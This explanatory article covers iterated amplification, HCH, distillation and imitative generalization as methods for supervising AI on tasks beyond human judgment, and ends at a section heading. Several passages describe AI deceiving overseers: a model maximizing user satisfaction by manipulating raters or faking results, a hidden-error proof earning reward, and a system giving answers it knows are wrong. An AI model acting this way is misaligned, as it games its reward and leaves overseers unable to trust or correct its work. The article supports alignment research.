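# Iterated amplification and imitative generalization: two ways to supervise AI beyond human ability

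## Supervising work that people cannot check

Iterated amplification and imitative generalization are two proposed methods for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot check without help. Both come from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend), and his colleagues. Machine-learning models learn from a training signal, meaning the labels, demonstrations or rewards that mark some outputs as better than others. If a task is too hard for the person or system that produces this signal to judge, training can still run, but it favours outputs that look right, even if they are wrong.

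### Where training signals come from

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by the source of their training signal. For some tasks, a program can compute the signal. In Go, for example, a computer can use the rules to determine who won, so it can score millions of games without human review. School mathematics also has answers that are right or wrong, which lets models learn from their mistakes. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* credits this for part of AI's rapid progress in the subject.

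Most useful tasks have no such program, so people supply the training signal instead. A person can demonstrate the task, for example by labelling an image or steering a robot by remote control. If the task is awkward to demonstrate, a person can judge the AI's attempts, and developers can fit a reward function (a rule that scores outputs) to those judgments.

Christiano and colleagues made a table that combines three sources of the training signal with two ways of using it, and gave an example for each of the six combinations. The two ways are supervised learning, in which the model learns to reproduce given outputs, and reinforcement learning, in which it tries things and receives a score.

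| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

The bottom row shows the progression best. No program measures whether a car drives "well", but a passenger can usually tell. Nobody can write a program to score transit systems either, and a resident who compares two plans for a city's buses and trains has little idea which will serve the city better in thirty years. Human demonstrations also fall short if the aim is a plan better than any a human planner could draw up. In 2018 researchers were only beginning to explore reinforcement learning from human judgments, which has since become a routine stage in training chatbots. Christiano and colleagues knew of no general method for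 the tasks in the right-hand column.

Their other examples of work beyond human scale are economic policy, the security of a large computer network and advancing the scientific frontier. A single person cannot do these jobs or take in enough information to judge how well someone else did them. In principle, results can help with the judging, as when several years of economic growth give some evidence about a policy, but a model that has to wait years for each grade will learn very slowly.

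Christiano and colleagues doubted that inverse reinforcement learning would get around this problem. The method infers people's goals from their behaviour, so that a developer could train a model on those goals even for tasks too hard for the people themselves. But the inference needs a model of human thinking accurate enough to predict what people would prefer if their cognitive limits were relaxed. Nobody ever observes those true preferences, so the data cannot show which model is correct.

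### A case from mathematics

Advancing the scientific frontier has since become a real example. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced a broad range of new results from an unreleased internal model and reported that each took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. The release held 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. It came out of an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

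Mathematics should be well suited to supervision, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. OpenAI supplied Lean versions of the proofs for about 42% of the main results in its collection, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Only a reader who understands the argument can check the other proofs. OpenAI warns in its notes to the collection that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

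A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them over a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Accounts differ on who caught the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), drawing on Scientific American, credits experts.

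Expert reading is slow, and there are few experts per topic. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own specialty. Seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the collection's results to be correct or fixable, Infobae reports, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. It is difficult for an overseer to know which proofs contain them.

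A passed Lean check certifies only the formal statement, so a person still has to confirm that it matches the claim in the paper. A month earlier, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, but a different one from the paper's, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch is therefore probably harmless here, but the computer had still checked something other than what readers of the paper supposed.

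These are difficulties in evaluating finished work, and nobody has shown that they harmed the training of OpenAI's model. But training a model on human judgments requires people to make the same kind of evaluation quickly and for a great many attempts. For an economic policy or a transit plan, there is no counterpart to Lean that could check the work.

### What happens when a proxy replaces the goal

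Developers who lack an accurate signal usually settle for a proxy, a short-term measure that correlates with what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction, which is easy to collect and may track long-term benefit to society fairly well as long as no one optimizes for it. A model trained with reinforcement learning to maximize it may instead keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. This is an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

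More optimization makes the problem worse. The score that a rater gives an answer can be written as *S* = *V* + *E*, where *V* is the answer's real value and *E* is the rater's error. Choosing the answer with the highest *S* favours high *E* just as much as high *V*. If *V* and *E* are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero, the expected real value of an answer with score *S* is *S*/2, so on average half of a high score is error. This is the mild case, because harder selection still brings better answers, though they are less good than they appear.

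The user-satisfaction case is worse because *V* and *E* are no longer independent. A capable model can find outputs that raise *E* directly, and at some point flattering or misleading the rater becomes easier than doing better work. *E*, the score, can then rise while *V*, the real value, falls. For example, if a model were rewarded for convincing a referee who had only an hour to check a proof, a proof with a well-hidden sign error would earn as much reward as a correct one.

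### Some terms

The overseer is the person, with or without help from AI, whose judgments supply the training signal. When a hospital trains a model to read chest scans, for example, the overseer could be a radiologist who labels the scans, or a radiologist working with a program that highlights suspicious regions.

Suppose the developers shuffle the hospital's scans, train the model on half of them and test it on the other half. The test cases are then IID (independent and identically distributed) with the training cases, meaning both are random draws from the same pool. A good test score is solid evidence that the model will do well on further scans from that pool. If the hospital buys a different scanner, the model faces a distribution shift, a difference between the cases it was trained on and the cases it now has to handle. New labels can fix that problem. But if the hospital wants to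 detect a disease so early that no radiologist can see it, nobody can supply the labels.

A prior is how plausible someone finds a claim before seeing how well it fits the data. Suppose one ward's scans have a printed mark in the corner, and most of that ward's patients are seriously ill. The rule "a mark in the corner means disease" might fit the old scans very well, but any radiologist would give it a low prior because a printed mark does not make people ill. A learning algorithm has no such prior unless its designers build one in.

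Finally, a safer method is competitive if it matches the ordinary one in cost and performance. If careful oversight made the scan-reader twenty times as expensive, or made it miss tumours that a rival product finds, most hospitals would buy the rival, and the safer method would protect few patients.

### Two responses

Iterated amplification extends what the overseer can judge. A person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of the current model, developers train the model to match those answers, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. The city planner who cannot assess a whole transit plan might manage it with assistants to estimate the traffic on each line and check the budget. If the assistance improves as the model does, the overseer's judgment can keep up with the model's abilities. The method depends on whether a person with such help judges better, and whether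 the helpers' mistakes stay out of the training signal.

Imitative generalization controls how a model generalizes from cases that people can judge to cases they cannot. Labels alone do not determine this, because a model could learn from the same labels either to give the true answer to every question or to give the answer that a well-informed person would believe. The two rules agree on questions that people answer correctly, so no amount of such data separates them, but they give different answers on harder questions. Imitative generalization searches for background knowledge that people can read and find plausible, then trains a model to predict what people would conclude from it about new cases. People can use the background knowledge to label a random sample of the new cases, which gives developers labels where they had none and turns a distribution shift back into an IID problem. The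 method's success then depends on the quality of the background knowledge.

A third proposal from the same period, debate, has two models argue for opposing answers while a person judges.

### History and place in the field

Christiano developed the ideas behind amplification in blog posts from 2014 onwards. The early posts were about systems that take whatever action their overseer would approve of, and by 2016 he was writing about how to build a more capable overseer out of a weaker one. In 2018 Ajeya Cotra wrote a summary, "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", that introduced many readers to the scheme. Christiano's paper with Shlegeris and Amodei followed later that year and reported experiments on small algorithmic puzzles, using a hand-written program instead of a human expert.

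Christiano turned to the generalization problem in a 2020 post, "Learning the prior". Beth Barnes restated the proposal in 2021 and named it imitative generalization. Both names are still used for the method.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from very capable AI systems. They see no fundamental barrier that would hold AI at human level, and they expect supervision to become harder as the gap between system and overseer widens. Their approach therefore uses AI to help people oversee sufficiently powerful systems. One of their examples of misalignment is a system that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong but that withstand human scrutiny. As with the scan-reader and the theorem-prover, people cannot tell whether the answers are right, but this system also has a motive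 to mislead them.

Their first line of defence against misalignment is to train a model that does not pursue the wrong goals. Developers improve their ability to tell good behaviour from bad ("amplified oversight"), use that oversight to guide the model, and work out which tasks they need to oversee for the model to behave well elsewhere ("robust training"). The second line, which includes monitoring and access control, is meant to limit the damage if the first fails.

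Iterated amplification belongs under amplified oversight because of its purpose. Imitative generalization fits the scheme less neatly. Like amplified oversight, it aims to yield judgments on cases that people could not otherwise assess, but it does this by controlling generalization, which is closer to robust training. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they concentrate on measures that developers can easily add to their existing training methods. Iterated amplification requires a question-answering process that runs alongside training, and imitative generalization requires a search through possible background knowledge before the final model can learn anything. To be competitive, either method would have to bring enough benefit to justify this extra work.

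## Amplification: answering a hard question through easier ones

In the amplification step of iterated amplification, a person works with copies of the current model. The training step that follows is called distillation. Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X, and write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the team of H and the copies of X.

H receives a question, Q, and thinks of a subquestion, Q₁, whose answer would help. A copy of X answers it with A₁. H reads A₁, asks Q₂, and continues until there are k subanswers, a number the developers choose beforehand. H then writes a final answer, A. Each copy of X works only on its own subquestion.

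The developers keep a transcript of the session, (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A). In the distillation step, Q and A serve as a training example for X. The transcript also records what H decided at each point, so the developers can train a second model to imitate those decisions and call on H less often.

### A worked example

A permutation σ is a rule that rearranges a set of items. It sends item x to σ(x), and applying it thirteen times sends x to σ¹³(x). Christiano and colleagues used computing such repeated applications as one of five test problems, with up to 64 items. H can look up a single application of σ in a table. To apply σ an even number of times, H applies it half that many times and then does so again. An odd number needs one extra application at the end.

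Suppose a permutation σ sends 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 5, and 5 back to 1. To find σ¹³(1), H first asks X for σ⁶(1), and X answers 4. H then asks X for σ⁶(4), and X answers 2. Finally, H looks up σ(2), which is 7, and gives that as the answer. H needs the first answer before asking the second question, so the copies of X have to work one after another.

This relies on X giving correct sixth powers. Without a trained model, H would have to send each subquestion to another person who follows the same rule, and the questions would form a three-level tree.

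| Power | People working on it | What each of them does |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | Asks for two sixth powers and makes one lookup |
| 6 | 2 | Asks for two third powers |
| 3 | 4 | Makes three lookups |

The four people at the bottom make twelve lookups between them, and the person at the top makes one. One person applying σ thirteen times would also need thirteen lookups, so the tree saves no work overall, but nobody in it has to take more than three steps. The tree's height also grows slowly, with σ⁶³ needing only two more levels than σ¹³. Once X has learned sixth powers, the lower levels are no longer needed, and H needs only two questions and a lookup.

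### Where the goal comes from

Anyone with the table can check that 7 is correct. Christiano and colleagues also work through an example that can't be checked this way, the choice between two designs for a public transit system. H can ask copies of X which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what might go wrong with each. These questions can be split further. To compare usefulness, a copy of X could identify groups of riders that each design would serve badly and forecast how many people would use it. To compare costs, it could find similar projects elsewhere and work out how this one differs.

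Suppose H learns that design A is cheaper and carries more commuters, while design B gives a poor district its first reliable bus service. To choose between them, H has to decide how much the district's service is worth, and more facts about buses will not settle that. Another person with the same subanswers could reasonably choose the other design. Value judgments also come up lower in the tree. For example, comparing costs means weighing costs now against costs decades away, which depends partly on interest rates and partly on how much people care about the future.

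Christiano and colleagues therefore describe the goal as implicit in how H coordinates the copies of X. H's choices about what to ask and how to weigh the answers define what counts as a good transit system, without anyone writing down a formula. X is supposed to learn this from the examples while it learns about ridership and construction costs. Eventually X can also help weigh the answers.

The more familiar approach is to write a reward function and then train a capable model to maximize it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, learns in a loop much like iterated amplification. A search through possible moves improves on the network's choices, and the network learns from the result. But the search favors moves that are likely to win, and the rules of the game define winning. Amplification has no such rule, so a person has to be part of the loop.

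With an implicit goal, training does not need a crude proxy for H's judgment, but it also has no outside standard to correct H. If H never asks about noise, noise will not count in the choice of transit system, and nothing in the training will reveal the omission.

### Documents too long to read

A real transit plan may be longer than H has time to read. Christiano and colleagues separate this kind of task into a large context, such as a hundred-page design document, and a short question about it, such as what the largest risks are. H can often split the question without reading the document. One copy of X might look for risks in the chapter on tunnels and another in the chapter on power supply. These questions can be split again until each depends on an isolated fact that someone can look up. H can also read small parts of the document when that helps.

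Ought, a research organization that has studied how people break tasks down, worked out a way for a worker to handle data too large to read. In *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, Ought gives the worker, H, fifteen minutes for each short task. That is too little time to read a list of a million numbers, let alone sort it, so H uses pointers, which are short labels that stand for pieces of data. H can pass a pointer along in a subquestion without looking at the data, or open it to see the data. A book can become a chain of pointers, each of which opens to reveal a few sentences and a pointer to the rest.

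To sort the million numbers, H could ask one copy of X to sort the first half of the list (#1), another to sort the second half (#2), and a third to merge the results. H would never have to read any of the numbers. Reading for risks is harder to divide up. If a danger arises from a sentence on page 12 combined with one on page 80, the team will find it only if someone asks a question that involves both sentences. Experiments are needed to find out how often real tasks can be divided cleanly.

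### How much help is enough

Splitting a question this way can be very inefficient, as in the permutation example, where seven people did what one patient person could have done. Christiano and colleagues argue that this does not matter much, because the team only has to do better than one copy of X. If ten copies do 10% better than one, X can still improve by training on their answers.

The shortest-path task shows how little H may need to contribute. X has to name the first step on the shortest route between two points in a network. H starts by asking X the same question, which gives one candidate. H gets a second candidate either by asking again or by picking a neighbouring point at random. H then discards any candidate not directly connected to the starting point. If both survive, H asks X for their distances to the destination and keeps the closer one. H doesn't know the route, but comparing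 two candidates works better than relying on one.

*My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), a summary whose first part Christiano reviewed, says that another round is useful only if amplification adds more ability than distillation loses. Distillation loses some because the trained model does not quite match the team. Small net gains can add up. If each round made the model 5% better on some measure, fifty rounds would make it more than eleven times as good. But the condition has to hold again at each new level of ability. Ten copies of a weak model may easily beat one copy, but once the model is strong, extra copies might not help, and progress would then stop.

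Christiano and colleagues expect the condition to hold because human organizations often do much better than individuals. They also think that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees. The copies can work one after another, which suits tasks that people find hard to do in parallel. Each copy is trained only to solve the problem it receives, so there are no office politics or conflicting incentives to manage. But a copy of X has only what it learned in training and what H tells it, whereas employees build up knowledge of a project over months.

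### HCH, the limit of repeated amplification

If H does better with a helper, H might do better still when each helper also has helpers. Let HCH₀ be H working alone, and let HCHₙ₊₁ be H consulting copies of HCHₙ. HCH is the limit as *n* grows, a tree of people who can each consult copies of HCH. The name is a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH".

Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in 2016) defines HCH through a person called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

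Even a shallow tree takes a lot of labour. If each person asks three subquestions, a tree with ten levels below the top contains 88,573 people. At fifteen minutes each, that is about eleven years of full-time work for one person. With twenty levels, the tree contains more than five billion people.

A commenter on Christiano's post noticed a gap in the definition of HCH that uses Hugh's machine. The definition requires only that the machine's answers match the answers Hugh gives when he uses it, and more than one set of answers may meet this requirement. If Hugh always asks the machine the same question he was given and repeats its answer, any answer satisfies the definition. Defining HCH as a limit of finite trees fixes this case, because Hugh has to answer alone at the bottom. But if Hugh always gives the opposite of the machine's answer, the result alternates between yes and no as the trees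 grow, so there is no limit. Neither problem arises if each subquestion is simpler than the question above it, as in the sequence 13, 6, 3, because every branch eventually ends.

Training goes through one level of questions at a time, and X learns to give the answers directly, so no developer would build the whole tree. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, corrects two common mistakes about this. Zhu explains that no model in the process ever thinks the way HCH does, and that readers should picture a cautious AI assistant in each box of the tree instead of a person. He also admits he was still confused about the sense in which HCH would approve of the final model's thinking.

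### Weak and strong HCH

In weak HCH, a person can only ask a question and get an answer. Suppose H asks a copy to read a chapter of the transit plan, and the answer raises a new doubt. H's next question goes to a fresh copy, who knows nothing about the earlier conversation unless H repeats it. In strong HCH, H can return to the earlier copy with a follow-up question. The people in the tree can also communicate directly and share an external memory. According to Zhu, Christiano usually means the strong form when he writes "HCH", although most readers have the weak form in mind.

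No one can save a copy of a real person and consult it again later. Ought suggests keeping written notes instead and giving them to whichever worker handles the follow-up. Anything the first worker understood but did not write down is lost.

Zhu illustrates the difference with a person who knows no calculus but has to design a rocket. Under weak HCH this looks very hard, because each copy also starts out knowing no calculus. Under strong HCH, the copies could gradually write down what they work out and build on it, much as ants build a colony that none of them understands.

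Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, compared the two forms mathematically in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He assumed that H can solve any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. He also assumed that training produces an optimal model. He asked which problems the model would answer correctly if H followed a suitable strategy.

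His follow-up post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, corrected his first result for weak HCH and showed that weak HCH can solve every problem in EXP, the problems that a computer can solve in exponentially many steps. The proof breaks a long computation into single steps. To find the computer's state after step *i*, H asks for its state after step *i* − 1 and for a few nearby symbols in its memory, then applies one rule. A computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps is too long to write out, but each step's number takes only about a hundred binary digits, so the messages stay short.

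In strong HCH, a short message can contain a pointer to a memory of any size. Strong HCH reaches R, the class of all yes-or-no problems that some program can settle in a finite time, however long. Hubinger's proofs give lower bounds, so either form of HCH might in principle solve more problems.

These results rest on idealized models. In the comments on Hubinger's first post, one reader objected that no physical machine is likely to solve such problems in general, so arguments about optimal models may have little bearing on the safety of models people can actually train. Another replied that results about the optimum are still useful, just as we have some reason to trust an algorithm if we can prove it would converge with unlimited data and computing power. The same reader doubted that polynomial time describes people well, since nobody could multiply a trillion numbers together.

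### How much each overseer sees

Developers must also choose how much information to show each person in the tree. A high-bandwidth overseer gets rich context, such as long passages of text, and has between fifteen minutes and a day to study it. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only very short messages from a limited set. This overseer can pass longer material to other copies through pointers but cannot read it.

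Restricting messages is a security measure. Some text, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, might cause an overseer to stop cooperating, and that overseer could pass it on to others. Large trees make this more likely. If each of the 88,573 people in the earlier example independently had a one-in-100,000 chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one would is about 59%.

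Developers could hope to check the overseer's response to every possible message if there were few enough of them. Christiano has guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and that 10³⁰ would probably not be. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ possible two-word phrases, while 10³⁰ corresponds to phrases of between seven and eight words. Checking 10⁸ inputs at one minute each would take about 190 person-years, which a large team could manage, but no team could check 10³⁰.

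The drawback is that overseers lose much of what they know how to do. A bilingual person can translate a sentence well without being able to explain how, but needs to see the whole sentence. Someone who sees two words at a time would need explicit rules for putting the pieces together. Zhu asked about translation in particular, and reports Christiano saying roughly that at some point one would have to rely on brute statistical regularities.

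If the list of possible inputs is short enough to check, developers could write down the overseer's response to each one and replace the person with a lookup table. So low-bandwidth oversight can work only if a very large arrangement of such tables can perform the task. This seems plausible for arithmetic but much less obvious for moral philosophy. Christiano has still leaned towards low-bandwidth oversight for very capable systems because of the security problem. High-bandwidth oversight is easier to try with present models and keeps more of people's common sense.

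### What HCH is supposed to guarantee

Christiano proposed HCH as the best way he knew to precisely define a person's "enlightened judgment", roughly what the person would conclude after thinking for a very long time. He acknowledged that it had plenty of problems. For HCH to play this role, the tree has to be able to reach the conclusions a person could reach given enough time, and those conclusions have to remain faithful to what that person wants.

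Zhu defends the first claim by arguing that great insights consist of chains of small ones. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove. Suppose that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ, down to 120, makes progress 100 times slower. Someone with an IQ of 120 could then prove the theorem in 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion years.

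The multiplication is correct, but the conclusion depends on the exchange rates, which Zhu supports with intuition and no measurements. The rates are based on the assumption that a less able person is merely slower. Extra time does not help if such a person would never have certain ideas or would not recognize them as important. Zhu reports that Christiano thinks there is a threshold of ability below which extra time is not enough, with chimpanzees below it and most people above it.

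Even if that is right, HCH has to get the benefit of two billion years of thought from people who each work for a short time. A mathematician who spends a decade on a problem develops a feel for it that they may never write down. Strong HCH can preserve written notes, but nobody has shown that notes are enough.

The second claim is also open to doubt, because people who are all trying to help can still produce a bad result together. Zhu imagines an operator who wants more revenue for YouTube. One group in the tree proposes raising the number of views, and another group, which does not know what the views are for, does this by counting each view three times. Neither group intends harm, but the result is useless to the operator.

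Christiano also saw a tension between the two claims. A more guarded person, who refuses to follow strange arguments or trust surprising answers, makes HCH more likely to reflect that person's interests but also less capable. Christiano left open whether a prudent person could make HCH both capable and likely to reflect their interests.

HCH also differs from any system that developers could train because it assumes a perfect imitation of Hugh. Christiano described versions that use a learning algorithm instead. One predicts what a person would say after consulting the algorithm, and another looks for the output that such a person would rate most highly. Neither can be more capable than the algorithm it uses, and Christiano did not know whether either would match it. His intuition was that the version that seeks high ratings probably could, but that the version that predicts answers probably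 could not. In later experiments, he, Shlegeris and Amodei trained X to predict answers, although they expected many important applications to use rewards instead.

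## Distillation: training one model to match the amplified system

Producing an amplified answer is slow and takes up H's time. Distillation trains X to give the same answer in a single run without H. The improved X then assists H in the next round of amplification.

*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) compares this process to a recursive algorithm, which solves a problem by calling itself on smaller ones. People supply a base case (answers to the easiest questions) and a recursive step (demonstrations of how to split harder questions and combine the results). In one example, a network that can already add learns to multiply. The base case includes facts such as 5 × 6 = 30, and the recursive step includes rewriting 8 × 17 as 8 × 10 + 8 × 7. The network can then work out slightly larger products, train on its own answers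 until it can give them directly, and move on to even larger products.

### Four processes at once

It is easiest to picture separate rounds of amplification and distillation, but Christiano and colleagues ran four processes in parallel:

1. H answers questions with X's help, while a program records every decision H makes.
2. A second model, H′, learns to predict those decisions, meaning each subquestion and the final answer.
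3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. The program stores each question with its answer.
4. X learns from the stored pairs by supervised learning.

Only the first process needs H. The third produces most of the data, which is possible because H′ has a much easier task than X. For permutations, H′ only has to learn H's halving rule, which works for every permutation and every power, while X has to learn to reach the answer in one run for any permutation of 64 items. H′ can therefore learn from far fewer examples and then generate training data for X without taking up H's time.

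However, H has to stay involved after the first few sessions. X's early answers are close to random, and H's responses to them don't help much in training H′ to respond to sensible answers. The answers H′ has to handle keep changing as X improves, so Christiano and colleagues kept updating H′ throughout training.

In the permutation task, X's abilities grow in a fixed order. H can find second and third powers by lookup alone, so Amplifyᴴ′(X) soon gets them right and X learns to copy the answers. The amplified system can then compute powers 4 to 7, because halving any of these exponents and rounding down gives 2 or 3. Powers 8 to 15 follow, then 16 to 31, and finally 32 to 63. At each stage, X is slightly less accurate than the amplified system it imitates, which is slightly less accurate than X was on the previous group of powers because it needs several of those answers to be right at once.

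This order works only if the training questions include all the subquestions. Christiano and colleagues gave each of the five groups an equal share of the questions. If they had drawn exponents evenly from 2 to 63, just over half the questions would have been about powers 32 to 63, and only about 3% would have been about the second and third powers, which all the others depend on.

X also has to learn from labels that change. The stored answer for σ¹³(1) may be anything early in training and settles on 7 only later. X helps to produce these labels, so a bad update to X can spoil the labels it learns from next. To reduce this risk, Christiano and colleagues gave H′ an assistant that used a running average of X's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) instead of the latest ones. The average covered about 1,000 batches of data, so one bad batch barely changed it. This technique is known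 as Polyak averaging. A full run had 100,000 to 200,000 batches, so the assistant was never far behind X. Early experiments suggested that averaging made training more stable, and it did not slow learning much. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, uses a slowly changing copy of the network in a similar way.

### What happens to the tree

When training ends, the developers keep X and discard the tree. X has no recursive structure, and each training example came from only one level of decomposition. X might therefore reach its answers by a completely different method from the tree's.

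The permutation from the earlier example shows what such a route could look like. It has a cycle that brings 1 back to itself after five steps, so thirteen steps from 1 lead to 7, just as three steps do. H's halving rule doesn't use cycles, but a model that sees the whole permutation could learn to. Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom to find another route important, because splitting a problem is often very inefficient. The drawback is that the subquestions in a transcript explain how the amplified system got its answer but may not explain how X did.

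Distillation can also fail even when every decomposition is correct. A tree may contain exponentially many calls to the model, and Evans and colleagues point out that one call cannot, in general, reproduce such a tree. A small network cannot learn to multiply large integers in one call even from correct labels, and the task would be harder if it had to produce the labels itself.

They still see some hope in AlphaZero, whose network compresses an enormous tree of possible games into a single run. The network plays imperfectly but impressively by human standards, and adding search during a match makes it much stronger. Iterated amplification could do something similar, with X answering easy questions directly and the amplified system handling those that X cannot. Hard questions would then still take a lot of time and compute, making the method less competitive.

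### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

AlphaZero's loop, in which a network learns from a search, is an example of expert iteration. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2019, first posted in 2017) explains how this works in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. Given a board position, one learned function, *p*, predicts which move the program will eventually choose, and another, *v*, predicts who will win. Before each move, the program runs a 1,600-step search, using *p* and *v* to decide which lines of play to explore. Training then brings *p* closer to the move the search chose, which makes the next search stronger. In iterated amplification, X corresponds to *p*, and H working with several copies of X corresponds to the search.

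The analogy fails in one respect. In AlphaGo Zero, *v* can learn from the result of any game, even if both players move at random. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on Christiano's post, observed that iterated amplification has no such signal. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments. Another commenter suggested that amplification is grounded too, because a person at the bottom of the tree answers without help.

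The permutation task supports both sides. Whenever H looks up σ(*x*), the answer is guaranteed to be correct, so the process does start from true facts. But nothing checks the answer for σ¹³(1), which will be right only if X's earlier answers were right and H combined them correctly. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) says that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while iterated amplification builds one from scratch.

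The Go example also hides the difference between a system's ability and its alignment, which matters in other tasks. Alex Mennen (2018) notes in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* that people often measure a Go program on a single scale. If a Go program wins more games, it is doing more of what its developers want. But a more capable designer of transit systems, for example, might just be better at getting bad plans approved. Christiano accepted that searching for ways to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not keep a system aligned. He hoped that letting an already well-meaning system think for longer might make it both more capable and better aligned.

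### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested whether the training loop could reach correct answers without labels for the full tasks. They chose five puzzles with known solutions and withheld those solutions from the amplification runs. For comparison, they trained other models on the solutions by ordinary supervised learning. A hand-written program replaced H and split each question by fixed rules.

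| Task | What X has to find | How the program splits the question | Queries to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of a permutation | Asks for half the power, twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable that a chain of earlier variables defines | Looks up the definition and asks for the two variables in it | 6,000 |
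| Union find | The label that belongs to a point's group in a network of separate groups | Asks for a point on the way to the labelled one, then for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of one-way links | Asks for the first step, then for the remaining distance | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all binary strings that fit a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\* | Fills the first blank with 0, then with 1, and adds the results | 10,000 |

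X was a Transformer, the type of network that underlies today's language models. It processed each context once, such as the full table of a permutation, and then answered many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster.

During training, the problems grew from size 8 to size 64, increasing whenever X could predict at least 85% of the stored answers. Those answers came from the amplified system, so X could move on to harder problems without anyone checking its work against the correct answers. If the subanswers contradicted each other, the program returned a question mark. In the shortest-path task, for example, this happened if X proposed a first step to a point with no link from the starting point. Christiano and colleagues didn't count question marks toward the 85%, because X could predict them easily without mastering the task. The models that learned from correct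 answers also needed to start with small problems, so the gradual increase gave amplification no special advantage.

Amplification solved all five tasks, with accuracy close to that of supervised learning and at worst a modest slowdown. Christiano and colleagues had hoped to keep up with supervised learning, which has strictly more information because it is given the correct answers.

The methods differed most in how much outside help they needed. Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the hand-written program, at least 400 times fewer. At one minute each, a person would need ten working weeks to answer 24,000 queries and more than eighty working years to provide ten million correct answers. X still trained on a very large number of examples, but H′ and X produced them.

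Producing those examples took about as much computation as training on them, which roughly doubled the computation per question. Each amplified answer required between three and ten calls to both X and H′, and X trained on each answer about ten times before the program deleted it. Christiano and colleagues ran the two jobs on separate machines, so training took no more wall-clock time.

The researchers acknowledged how much they had simplified the problem. A program split the questions by a fixed rule, so the experiment could not show whether people can break up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn their much messier ways of doing so. The puzzles had known answers, which made success easy to measure, but the method is meant for tasks without known answers. X learned only by copying answers. The questions in the experiment also already covered all the subquestions, whereas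 the developers of a transit planner would have to foresee that X needs practice at estimating tunnel costs and correcting faulty passenger counts.

Evans and colleagues add that X started afresh for each puzzle and only broke problems into smaller problems of the same kind, such as a shortest-path question into other shortest-path questions. A question about a transit plan leads to questions about geology, interest rates and fairness, and one model would have to handle them all. As of mid-2019, they knew of no other published implementation of the method, and none that dealt with natural language.

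The experiment is therefore good evidence that the loop can be stable and need little human input when the decomposition is known and reliable, but much weaker evidence about how much human input realistic tasks would need. Christiano and colleagues expected H′ to need far more data for those tasks, and thought it might have to be a high-quality language model. They still expected the method to reduce the amount of human data needed, because splitting a question with X's help is easier than answering it without help. That seems likely for any single question, but the reduction in the experiment also depended on one short rule that covered millions of questions, and real tasks may have no such rule.

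### Copying answers or earning approval

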